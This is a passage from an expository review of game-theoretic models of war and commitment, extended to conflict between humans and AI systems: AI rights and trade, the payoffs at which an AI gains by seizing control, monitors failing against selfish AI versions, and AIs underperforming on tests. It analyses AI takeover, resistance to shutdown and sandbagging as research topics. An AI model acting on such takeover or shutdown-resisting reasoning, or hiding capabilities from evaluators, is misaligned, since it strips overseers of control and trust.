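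The models of Fearon and Powell imply that a rising state should avoid war and wait, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they fought the Second World War. The theory is also hard to test because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, it depends on how leaders expected power to change, while most data show only how power did change. A historian who already knows that a war happened can easily find a leader who feared decline.

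### Limiting, sharing or pledging power

The rising side has a strong interest in solving the problem, because it may lose everything in an early war. In the two-period example, it would gain by limiting its own growth so that its opponent's chance of winning fell only to 0.6. It could then expect at least 0.3 from peace, compared with 0.1 from war. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides have full information and can negotiate over the sources of their power. States sometimes create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes, and a halt to AI development, which Mohseni considers, would be a similar remedy.

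An agreed limit on a party's power has to last. A state that has closed a weapons factory can reopen it, so the other side must be able to detect this in time and still be strong enough to respond. Tanks are easier to monitor than research. A party that is much better at planning may also grow stronger in ways its rival does not recognise.

The rising side can hand over some of what makes it strong instead of limiting its growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When a great power gained territory, it was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack. But some sources of power, such as a skilled population, are impossible to transfer. Others, like the mountain pass, are hard to divide, and handing them over may make the recipient too strong.

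Giving a hostage leaves the balance of power unchanged, but the side that gives it has more to lose by breaking its promise. A king might send his son to live at a rival's court, or a firm might deposit money that it would lose by cheating. For the declining side to do as well from peace as from war, the rising side must accept 0.3 in the second period instead of the 0.6 it could get by fighting, so it has to pledge something it values at 0.3 or more. The rising side must also trust its rival to return the pledge. The rival, in turn, must be able to stop the rising side from taking the pledge back by force, which becomes harder as the rising side grows stronger.

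### England after 1688

Political institutions can also help make promises believable within a state. North and Weingast studied how the English government came to make believable promises to its lenders in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989).

A king who wants to borrow again may still not repay, because a king fighting for his throne cares little about future loans. He may also find another lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. In the repeated game, these new lenders raised *P*, his payoff after the relationship ended.

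The early Stuart kings obtained most of their loans by threats. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent, and repaid the lenders in 1628.

The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and gave Parliament much more power. The Crown could no longer raise new taxes or change the terms of loans without Parliament's consent. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Since Parliament represented wealthy people, many of the Crown's potential victims could now veto attempts to take their money.

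North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown kept to these rules. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove another was credible. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed much of the Crown's temptation to break them. This revenue also allowed William to fight a major war against France. Parliament could not easily abuse its new position, because only the Crown could propose spending, independent courts protected property, and the central administration that earlier kings had used to interfere with property no longer existed.

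In 1694 the English government's lenders formed the Bank of England. The Bank handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payments if the government had not paid its interest. The government could not easily cheat its old lenders while drawing on a new loan, so cheating them would have put its access to credit at risk.

Government debt rose from about £1 million (2–3 percent of national income) in 1688 to nearly £17 million (about 40 percent) in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have supplied so much more money at falling rates unless they trusted the government more.

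The timing is less convincing than the total, since lenders still demanded 14 percent five years after the Revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that British rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades, partly because of wars. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found no sign that the Revolution changed the return on private investments, and concluded that English property had been fairly secure long before it. These findings weaken the claim that the new constitution quickly transformed the economy, but leave open the narrower claim that it helped the government borrow.

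Hough and Grier, in *England*, object that North and Weingast ignored the causes of the Revolution. They emphasise an alliance between merchants and the navy that had been growing since 1600. If they are right, lenders may have trusted the new government partly because their allies controlled armed force. North and Weingast themselves think the opposition would probably have failed against a Crown with a standing army. The rules bound the king because his opponents were already strong enough to defeat him, and the constitution then helped them keep that strength.

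### Extending the vote

The poor can also be the party with the temporary advantage. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extended the vote because they feared revolution and could not credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth once the danger had passed. The vote gave the poor a share of power that would outlast the crisis. In a later book (2006), they stress that political institutions affect who will hold power in the future as well as who benefits today.

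Suppose the poor receive 40 a year when they pose no threat, and the elite can raise this to 80 by sharing its wealth. A revolution would bring the poor 60 a year. If they can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, temporary payments give them an average of 44, so they revolt unless they get the vote. If they can threaten it in seven years out of ten, the average is 68, and the elite can keep power by paying them in those years. A frequent threat of revolution therefore makes democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

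In their model, the elite cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that once people have votes and parties, excluding them again is relatively difficult. The model's conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. A vote is a better guarantee than a promise only if the voters can defend it, and a majority that a government needs as workers and soldiers is in a good position to do so. A small minority, or a population whose labour nobody needs, could lose the vote as easily as it could lose a payment.

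Historians have other explanations for the reforms. Elites may have changed their values, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, agree that the possibility of violence helped bring about reform in Britain, but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself.

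The formal result also needed correcting. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised the original paper's main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responded to the revision by treating democracy as a matter of degree. That description fits Britain's three reforms better than a single, complete transfer of power does. Each reform gave the vote to only some of those who lacked it, so the elite kept part of its power and many people still had to rely on the elite's promises.

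## Rights and trade between humans and AI systems

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Britain's elite gave the poor the vote because the poor would not have believed a mere promise to share. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose legal rights for AI systems for a similar reason. They argue that letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue would make people safer, because both sides would then gain more from trade than from fighting.

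Salib and Goldstein's argument covers AI systems that can anticipate what others will do and that pursue goals people do not want, a condition researchers call misalignment. It concerns how these systems behave, so it does not depend on whether they are conscious. It is limited to systems of "moderate power", which fall between low-power systems that people can reliably control and high-power systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein think this range is very wide.

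### Why each side might attack first

The law now treats an AI system as its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it with the backing of courts and police. Salib and Goldstein expect developers to do this to misaligned systems, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement with 80 percent overlap. The system has reason to resist because it cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down.

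The model is a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, since a weaker attack would invite a counterattack. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
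|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Fighting destroys some of what there is to win. A side does better by attacking than by being caught on the defensive, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

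Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AI for attacking would not deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down whether or not it attacks. They cite Stigler's work on marginal deterrence.

### Rights against shutdown alone

One remedy would be to forbid owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them almost all the time. The AI would then choose whether to attack or obey, and humans would choose whether to exploit it or leave it alone.

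| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI, whatever it does. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Both sides do better than in a war, but the peace depends on exploitation. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it would gain 2,000 by attacking them.

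The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. In the first table, humans get 5,000 by attacking an AI that holds back. Rights against shutdown transfer 1,500 of this to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, so a one-sided attack must be worth more than 4,000. If it were worth only 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer would keep the peace.

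Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would keep such a promise. Everything the AI gains from these rights comes at humans' expense, so humans always have a reason to take the rights back. An AI that expects this will attack while it can. If the AI is growing stronger, humans also have the usual motive for preventive war.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AI systems make ordinary deals that courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing power to use as it likes. A contract not to attack each other would not prevent conflict, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

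Small deals also tempt people to cheat, because a buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying. A contract removes this temptation by letting the victim sue. The table shows how each party's payoff from a deal depends on whether the parties keep their promises.

| | Neither performs | Only one performs | Both perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No enforceable contract** | 1 each | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 3 each |
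| **Enforceable contract** | 1 each | 2 each, after a lawsuit | 3 each |

An AI's right to make contracts is of little use without the right to own property, because its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. The AI also needs the right under tort law to sue anyone who damages it. If people could destroy the AI at will, their offers would be more like threats. Salib and Goldstein compare this lack of protection to the Portuguese Inquisition's seizure of assets from wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to the victims could not recover it, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

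They would not give AI systems every right that people have. Rights to reproduce or improve themselves could let AI systems outgrow humans quickly, and a right to privacy would make their strength harder to judge. They take no firm view on political rights, since foreign companies already trade securely in countries where they cannot vote.

Each completed deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a one-sided attack. The first game then becomes the following one.

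| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that keeps trading. Humans also have less reason to revoke these rights than to revoke rights against shutdown, because trade makes humans richer too.

Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that trade can reduce hostility, but in each case both sides were human and neither was far more capable.

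### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 deals makes peace look easier than it is because it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if each side values later deals less than earlier ones, even an endless series of deals has a limited total value. With a discount factor of *δ* from one deal to the next, the series is worth *3/(1 − δ)*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000.

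The value of a year's trade is a more useful measure than the number of deals. If each side values next year at 95 percent of this one, trade has to bring it more than 250 a year to outweigh a prize of 5,000, or more than 500 a year at 90 percent. An AI might value next year at only 90 percent if it saw a one in ten chance each year that humans would cancel its rights.

In the model, a side that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, whatever it has already earned from trade. In practice, an AI that had completed 1,667 deals would probably keep much of what it had bought and could then attack for more. Peace therefore requires enough valuable future trade, however much has already taken place. It also requires that neither side know which deal will be the last, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. At the last deal, an attack would bring 5,000 and trade only 3, and both sides would foresee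 this.

### What people could still sell

Humans could at first sell the AI resources such as land or computers, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, they would have to sell their labour. Humans may stay better than machines at some tasks for a while, such as delicate manual work. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to disappear eventually, and base their argument for long-run trade on comparative advantage.

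A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it, even if the others are better at it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the taxes herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

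An AI that can copy itself may be short of computer chips or energy rather than time. Suppose it wants only to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it could hire people to maintain its servers and use the chips this frees to search for more primes. People can live without advanced chips, so the AI could pay them with things it has plenty of, such as medical discoveries. If energy is scarce, however, people use energy the AI needs. The AI would do better to seize the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

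This trade could continue even if AI systems became more capable. The more an AI can achieve with each chip, the more it loses by using chips for routine work. A very capable AI might also develop nuclear fusion and no longer have to compete with people for energy.

Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who keep what they own, but it does not show that trading is better for the AI than taking their property. Suppose hiring a worker frees up chips worth 10 a year to an AI, and the AI could use the land and energy that keep the worker alive to make something worth 12. The AI gains from hiring the worker but gains more from seizing the land and energy, unless it would lose more than the extra 2 by doing so. The case for trade therefore depends on people being able to inflict large enough losses on an AI that attacks them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would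 not restrain an AI that could attack with trivial losses and had no use for human labour. Mohseni argues that mutual benefit becomes unstable as the gap in capability grows.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Even with enough trade, peace is not certain. In the final table, each side does best by trading if the other trades and by attacking if the other attacks. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but they expect the two sides to choose trade because both would do much better. However, each side's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to attack.

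| Value of continued trade to each side | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still the better choice |
|---|---|
| **5,001** | 0.1 percent |
| **6,000** | 50 percent |
| **10,000** | 83 percent |

If trade is worth only as much as 1,667 deals, a suspicion of one in five hundred is enough to start a war.

Salib and Goldstein think law can help by showing each side what to expect. Humans could grant AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak enough to control. This would be a convincing signal because humans would be giving up the chance to exploit the systems. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that humans could cancel the rights if an AI did something frightening. An AI that expected humans to cancel its rights after any scare would have less reason to rely on them.

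The original game may not be a prisoner's dilemma either. Salib and Goldstein chose that model partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they accept that an assurance game is also plausible. If fighting destroyed so much that a one-sided attack brought the attacker only 2,500, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone even without trade. The main problem would then be each side's fear that the other might attack, and they would need reassurance more than new gains.

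Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, describes a situation in which humanity and an AI could each destroy the other, and warns that trying to control the AI might cause the war people hope to prevent. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, explain that Totschnig treats this as an assurance game. Totschnig concludes that humanity should surrender first if the AI is likely enough to be cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass object that the model gives each side only one turn, and that people could show over time that they are willing to cooperate.

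Mossakowski and Grass hope for a relationship in which each side tries to benefit the other. Each side would need to understand the other's goals, believe that the other cares about its goals in return, and be able to detect and penalize betrayal. They argue that current AI development meets none of these conditions. Trade under contract requires less, because a court can order compensation for a broken promise even if neither side cares about the other.

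### When an AI gains by seizing control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the AI's decision in more detail. The AI earns 1 unit of reward in each period it runs, and humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can instead seize control, which carries a penalty of *C*. It then earns nothing in the period of the takeover, but runs forever after with no risk of shutdown.

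Suppose an AI has a discount factor of *δ*, faces a chance *p* of being shut down if it stays under human control, and bears a cost *C* if it seizes control. Staying is worth *1/(1 − δ(1 − p))* to the AI, and seizing control is worth *δ/(1 − δ) − C*. If *δ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, staying is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains by seizing control if *C* is less than 48.75. If *δ* is 0.9 and *p* is 10 percent, it gains only if *C* is less than 3.74. If *δ* is 0.5, the AI would not seize control even if *p* were 50 percent, because it discounts future payoffs too heavily.

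Saklakov then argues that if humans know the AI would gain by seizing control, they will try to shut it down first. The AI expects this and has no reason to hold back, so peace is unstable. Peace can last if the AI would lose by fighting, but even then humans may attack if they do not trust it. Saklakov prefers to solve this by giving the AI values that make it extremely averse to harming people.

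Saklakov's formulas can also help compare trade with rights against shutdown. The table keeps *δ* at 0.99. The last column gives the increase in reward that trade would have to provide to the AI under human control to remove its motive for a takeover in which it would lose nothing.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of staying under human control | Highest cost the AI would pay to seize control | Increase in reward needed from trade |
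|---|---|---|---|
| **1 percent** | 50.25 | 48.75 | 97 percent |
| **0.1 percent** | 91 | 8 | 9 percent |
| **Zero** | 100 | It would not seize control | None |

On these figures, protection against shutdown removes much of the AI's incentive for conflict with humans, and trade can remove the rest if the risk of shutdown is already low. This result is more favourable to such protection than Salib and Goldstein's, but it holds only if the AI believes that humans will keep the risk low.

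Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If takeovers succeeded half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, trying to seize control would be worth at most 49.5 to the AI, slightly less than the 50.25 it could expect from staying under human control with a 1 percent chance of shutdown. An AI of moderate power might therefore have no reason to attack, even without trade or new rights.

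### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. They suggest this may be realistic for AI systems, because millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. The first system with general human-level abilities might also attract money that would otherwise go to its rivals.

The assumption that each side acts as a single agent is less realistic for humans. In Salib and Goldstein's own account, a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company may not weigh that risk as a united humanity would. A single company or government could also provoke a conflict that would leave everyone else worse off.

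Saklakov conjectures that one AI with a reason to seize control could destabilise relations among all the others. If each of 100 AI systems had an independent 1 percent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attacking would be 63 percent. If trade were worth 6,000 to humans and any one system could do as much damage as all of them together, humans would do better to attack first. But the other systems would also lose if war ended their trade with humans, so they might help stop the attacker, much as German towns punished merchants who broke an embargo.

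Saklakov suggests that rival human factions might also compete for an AI's support by offering it rewards. Even an AI that would not fight humanity as a whole might then help some people against others.

Separate AI systems could also become more united over time. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes how they might first go on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money for shared projects and protect one another from attack. They would not need a state of their own to fight, because a conflict with humans could begin as a civil war.

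### Misjudged strength and missing limits

Goldstein applies Fearon's explanations of war to conflict between humans and AI systems and expects bargaining to fail more easily than it does between states. One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely an AI system is to win a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and AI systems may use unfamiliar strategies in conditions where people have not tested them. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently, and many humans may refuse to believe that a machine could beat them.

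Humans can run a copy of an AI system thousands of times and inspect how it works, which gives them ways of judging its strength that generals do not have with an enemy army. But Mossakowski and Grass cite studies in which AI models recognised that they were being tested and could deliberately underperform, so reassuring test results may be unreliable.

Goldstein also worries that a war with AI systems would be harder to limit. Schelling argued that enemies can often agree on limits without talking if there is what he called a focal point, a boundary obvious to both, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the usual limits would not protect both sides equally.

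In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. A shared boundary can give both sides that confidence. Goldstein suggests creating more common ground, perhaps by giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions.

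### Whether rights would make AI systems stronger

AI systems that can own property could buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make things worse if a system of moderate power used its wealth to become a high-power one. It might trade peacefully until it no longer needed humans, then attack when they could not win.

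They reply that a system of moderate power would attack almost at once if it had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the war. This reply depends heavily on the original game being a prisoner's dilemma. If it is an assurance game, or if an attack would probably fail, there might have been no war without rights, and granting them could create a new danger.

Trade has two opposite effects under Powell's condition for war. It increases what both sides would lose by fighting, which favours peace. But if the AI invests its profits in becoming stronger, trade also increases the shift in power that humans have to fear. Goldstein expects that shift to be large in any case, because more data and computing power tend to make AI systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to design better AI systems. Some agreements would themselves change the balance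 of power, for example by weakening the AI with an off-switch or strengthening it with the right to improve itself.

Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights, such as duties not to improve itself without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. An AI with rights would have money and contracts to lose, so penalties could deter it. They think the penalty should reflect how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

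Humans could also prepare ways to harm an AI that attacked them. An off-switch could deter an AI even if it did not work every time. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to seize power. This might hurt the AI far more than humans, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips. But the system would have to survive the first attack, like any other means of retaliation.

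The law might forbid AI systems from improving at some of the tasks that humans still do best. This would preserve a reason to trade, but humans would lose the benefit of having machines do that work. Such a ban would be hardest to enforce against the most capable systems, which might have the most to gain from doing without human labour.

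## Whether mutual benefit survives when the stronger side needs nothing

Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems so powerful that they would need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Mohseni studies how people would fare both as AI approaches that level of power and after it gets there. Mohseni tests the hope that humans and AI will always need each other and will therefore both benefit from the relationship, whatever the AI's goals are.

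### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises, and they do not all have the same kind of support.

1. Mutualism between humans and AI lasts only as long as people are better off than they were before AI. This is true by definition.
2. People are better off than before only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. Mohseni proves this in a model.
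3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage. Mohseni assumes this.
4. AI systems go on caring enough only while something reliably penalises the versions that care less. Mohseni proves this too, but assumes that versions which keep more resources spread faster.

The first three premises imply that mutualism with a very capable AI depends on the AI caring about people. According to the fourth, this care will not last without penalties.

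The model uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **κ** | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| **θ** | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people, from 0 to 1 |
| **γ** | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| **α** | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
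| **b_H** | People's payoff before AI |
| **x_h** | The share of resources that keeps people at that level |

"Care" here describes how the AI behaves, and Mohseni makes no claim about what it feels.

The two sides divide one unit of resources. A share *x* gives people a payoff of *1 − e^(−sx)*, where *s* is how productively they can use resources. Before AI, they had the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their payoff, *b_H*, was 0.632. AI raises *s*, which lets people live as well as before on a smaller share. If *s* is 5, the share they need, *x_h*, is 0.2.

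### What leverage can secure without care

Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but produces only *κθ* without people's help, and it loses *κγ* to whatever harm they can do. A deal that gives people a share *x*, large enough to keep them working, brings the AI *κ(1 − x)*. It prefers the deal if *κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ)*, which means that *x* must be less than *1 − θ + γ*. People need more than *x_h* to be better off than before. A deal can satisfy both sides only if

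*x_h < 1 − θ + γ*

The condition no longer includes capability, because a more capable AI gains more from people's help but could also produce more without it. Greater capability therefore threatens people only if it makes the AI more independent or harder to hurt.

The table takes *x_h* as 0.2.

| Independence (*θ*) | Cost people can impose (*γ*) | Limit on what the AI would leave people | More than the 0.2 they need? |
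|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |

In the third row, deterrence protects people. The AI keeps less than 0.8 of its full output but would have 0.9 if people did not exist, so Mohseni does not count this as mutualism. The protection also shrinks as the AI improves. Sabotage that destroys 15 units removes 15 percent of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 1.5 percent of the output of one that can produce 1,000.

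Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. An AI with all the bargaining power gives them just enough to keep them working, or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is better for them. Suppose people need a share of 0.05 to keep working, and a breakdown would halve their old payoff of 0.632. They would end up with 0.316, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefited both sides was possible without care in 62 percent of them, but the parties reached one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

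Competition among AI systems for human partners would help, but it could not raise people's share above *1 − θ*, the value of their cooperation.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. To become fully independent, AI would have to do all the work people do, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on people need not end. The model cannot determine whether it will end, so Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people.

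### How much an independent AI would have to care

Now suppose that the AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, so *θ* is 1 and *γ* is 0. By leaving people a share *x_h*, the AI gives up *κx_h* of its own output and brings about a human payoff of *b_H*. It gains from this only if *αb_H > (1 − α)κx_h*. The alignment needed is therefore at least

*κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)*

A larger share would not lower this figure, because each extra unit of resources adds less to people's welfare than the one before. An AI with all the bargaining power has to care even more, because it must still want to give when people have almost reached *x_h*.

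| Capability (*κ*) | Least alignment needed under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so they are less precise than they look. If we counted the AI's output in units a hundred times larger, the 0.97 in the second row would become 0.24, though the AI's behavior would not change. Mohseni stresses that only the upward trend is meaningful, and only if the units stay fixed.

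The trend depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at their old standard of living. When Mohseni let the value of the AI's goal grow with capability, about 42 percent of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with none when that value did not grow.

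People might also need fewer resources as technology improves. If *x_h* fell from 0.2 to 0.02 while *κ* rose from 10 to 100, the minimum would stay at 0.76. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use anything it gets.

### Halting the transition

While people still have leverage, they could halt the development of more independent AI and keep their current terms. In Mohseni's two-period model, they do this whenever they expect the next bargain to be worse.

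In one example, the AI's alignment is 0.8 and people have a payoff of 0.95 in the first period. By the second, the AI would be fifty times as capable, and people could get the same payoff from 0.3 of the resources. Both sides could gain if development continued and people received slightly more than that share. But if the AI were by then fully independent and had all the bargaining power, people would end up with about 0.13, so they halt development. This is a commitment problem, since a believable promise of 0.3 of the resources would make halting unnecessary.

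A moderate amount of care can make such wasteful halts more common. They occurred in 65 percent of the second-period situations Mohseni examined when the AI did not care about people, 86 percent when its alignment was 0.8, and none when it was 0.998 or higher. A moderately aligned AI gives people a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing.

A device that bound the AI to later terms would also solve the problem, but it would have to keep binding an AI that might one day outthink its enforcers. People would get better terms by setting it up early, while they can still threaten to halt the AI. Rules that halt any AI found to be highly capable can also give systems a reason to hide what they can do.

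### Selection among AI systems

Developers copy some versions of an AI system and retire others, so the caring versions may not spread. Suppose each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A caring version that leaves people a fraction 0.2 of its resources keeps 0.8, while a selfish version keeps everything except what it loses in penalties. If monitors catch selfish versions with probability *q* and take a fraction *σ* of their resources, the selfish versions outgrow the caring ones when *σq* is less than 0.2. If the penalty is half their resources, monitors would have to catch at least 40 percent of selfish versions to prevent this.

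The monitors may be AI systems from the same population. Mohseni shows that this creates a tipping point, because detection gets worse as selfish versions replace the caring ones that do the monitoring. If monitors catch 80 percent of selfish versions when almost the whole population is caring, selfish versions die out if they make up less than half the population and take over if they make up more.

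One exceptionally caring AI would not be enough to protect people, because its gifts reduce the need for other systems to give, and it grows more slowly than they do.

This result assumes that a version spreads by gaining resources. As long as AI systems are products, their developers decide which ones to copy, and a version that customers distrust may be copied less even if it keeps more for itself. Mohseni counts both developers' choices and customers' distrust as sanctions. They would be weaker against systems that owned property and could pay for their own copies, which is another problem for proposals to give AI systems economic rights.

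### Leverage belongs to whoever holds the chokepoint

An AI may depend on people without depending on any particular group of them. Suppose two identical regions can each supply all the chips an AI needs, and each would have a payoff of 0.3 if it sold nothing. If one region asks for a payoff of 0.6, the other can make the sale by asking for 0.55, and they keep undercutting each other until they reach 0.3. Both regions end up below their old payoff of 0.632, however badly the AI needs chips. Medieval merchants had much the same problem before they formed guilds.

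Mohseni concludes that control over chips and data centres gives leverage to whoever holds it, not to people in general. In one calculation, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its old standard of living without any care from the AI until *θ* passes 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a breakdown. With the elite's values for both, the majority would also need no care at *θ* = 0.5.

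If AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and *α* measures how much they care about everyone else.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose influence without bargaining with an AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without human work and thought. Workers earn about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.

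This could happen without anyone intending it. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that do not, and the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

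In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, elites shared power with people who could threaten a revolution. Even if AI weakened that threat, citizens would still have the vote at first, and could use it to tax AI profits and share them out before losing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because losing economic influence would also weaken people's hold on politics and culture. They describe how that could happen but don't estimate how fast, which matters because voters would need time to notice and respond.

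### Comparative advantage and the fate of working horses

Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that, because of comparative advantage, people might keep well-paid work even if AI did every task better. More abundant AI would not change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for AI.

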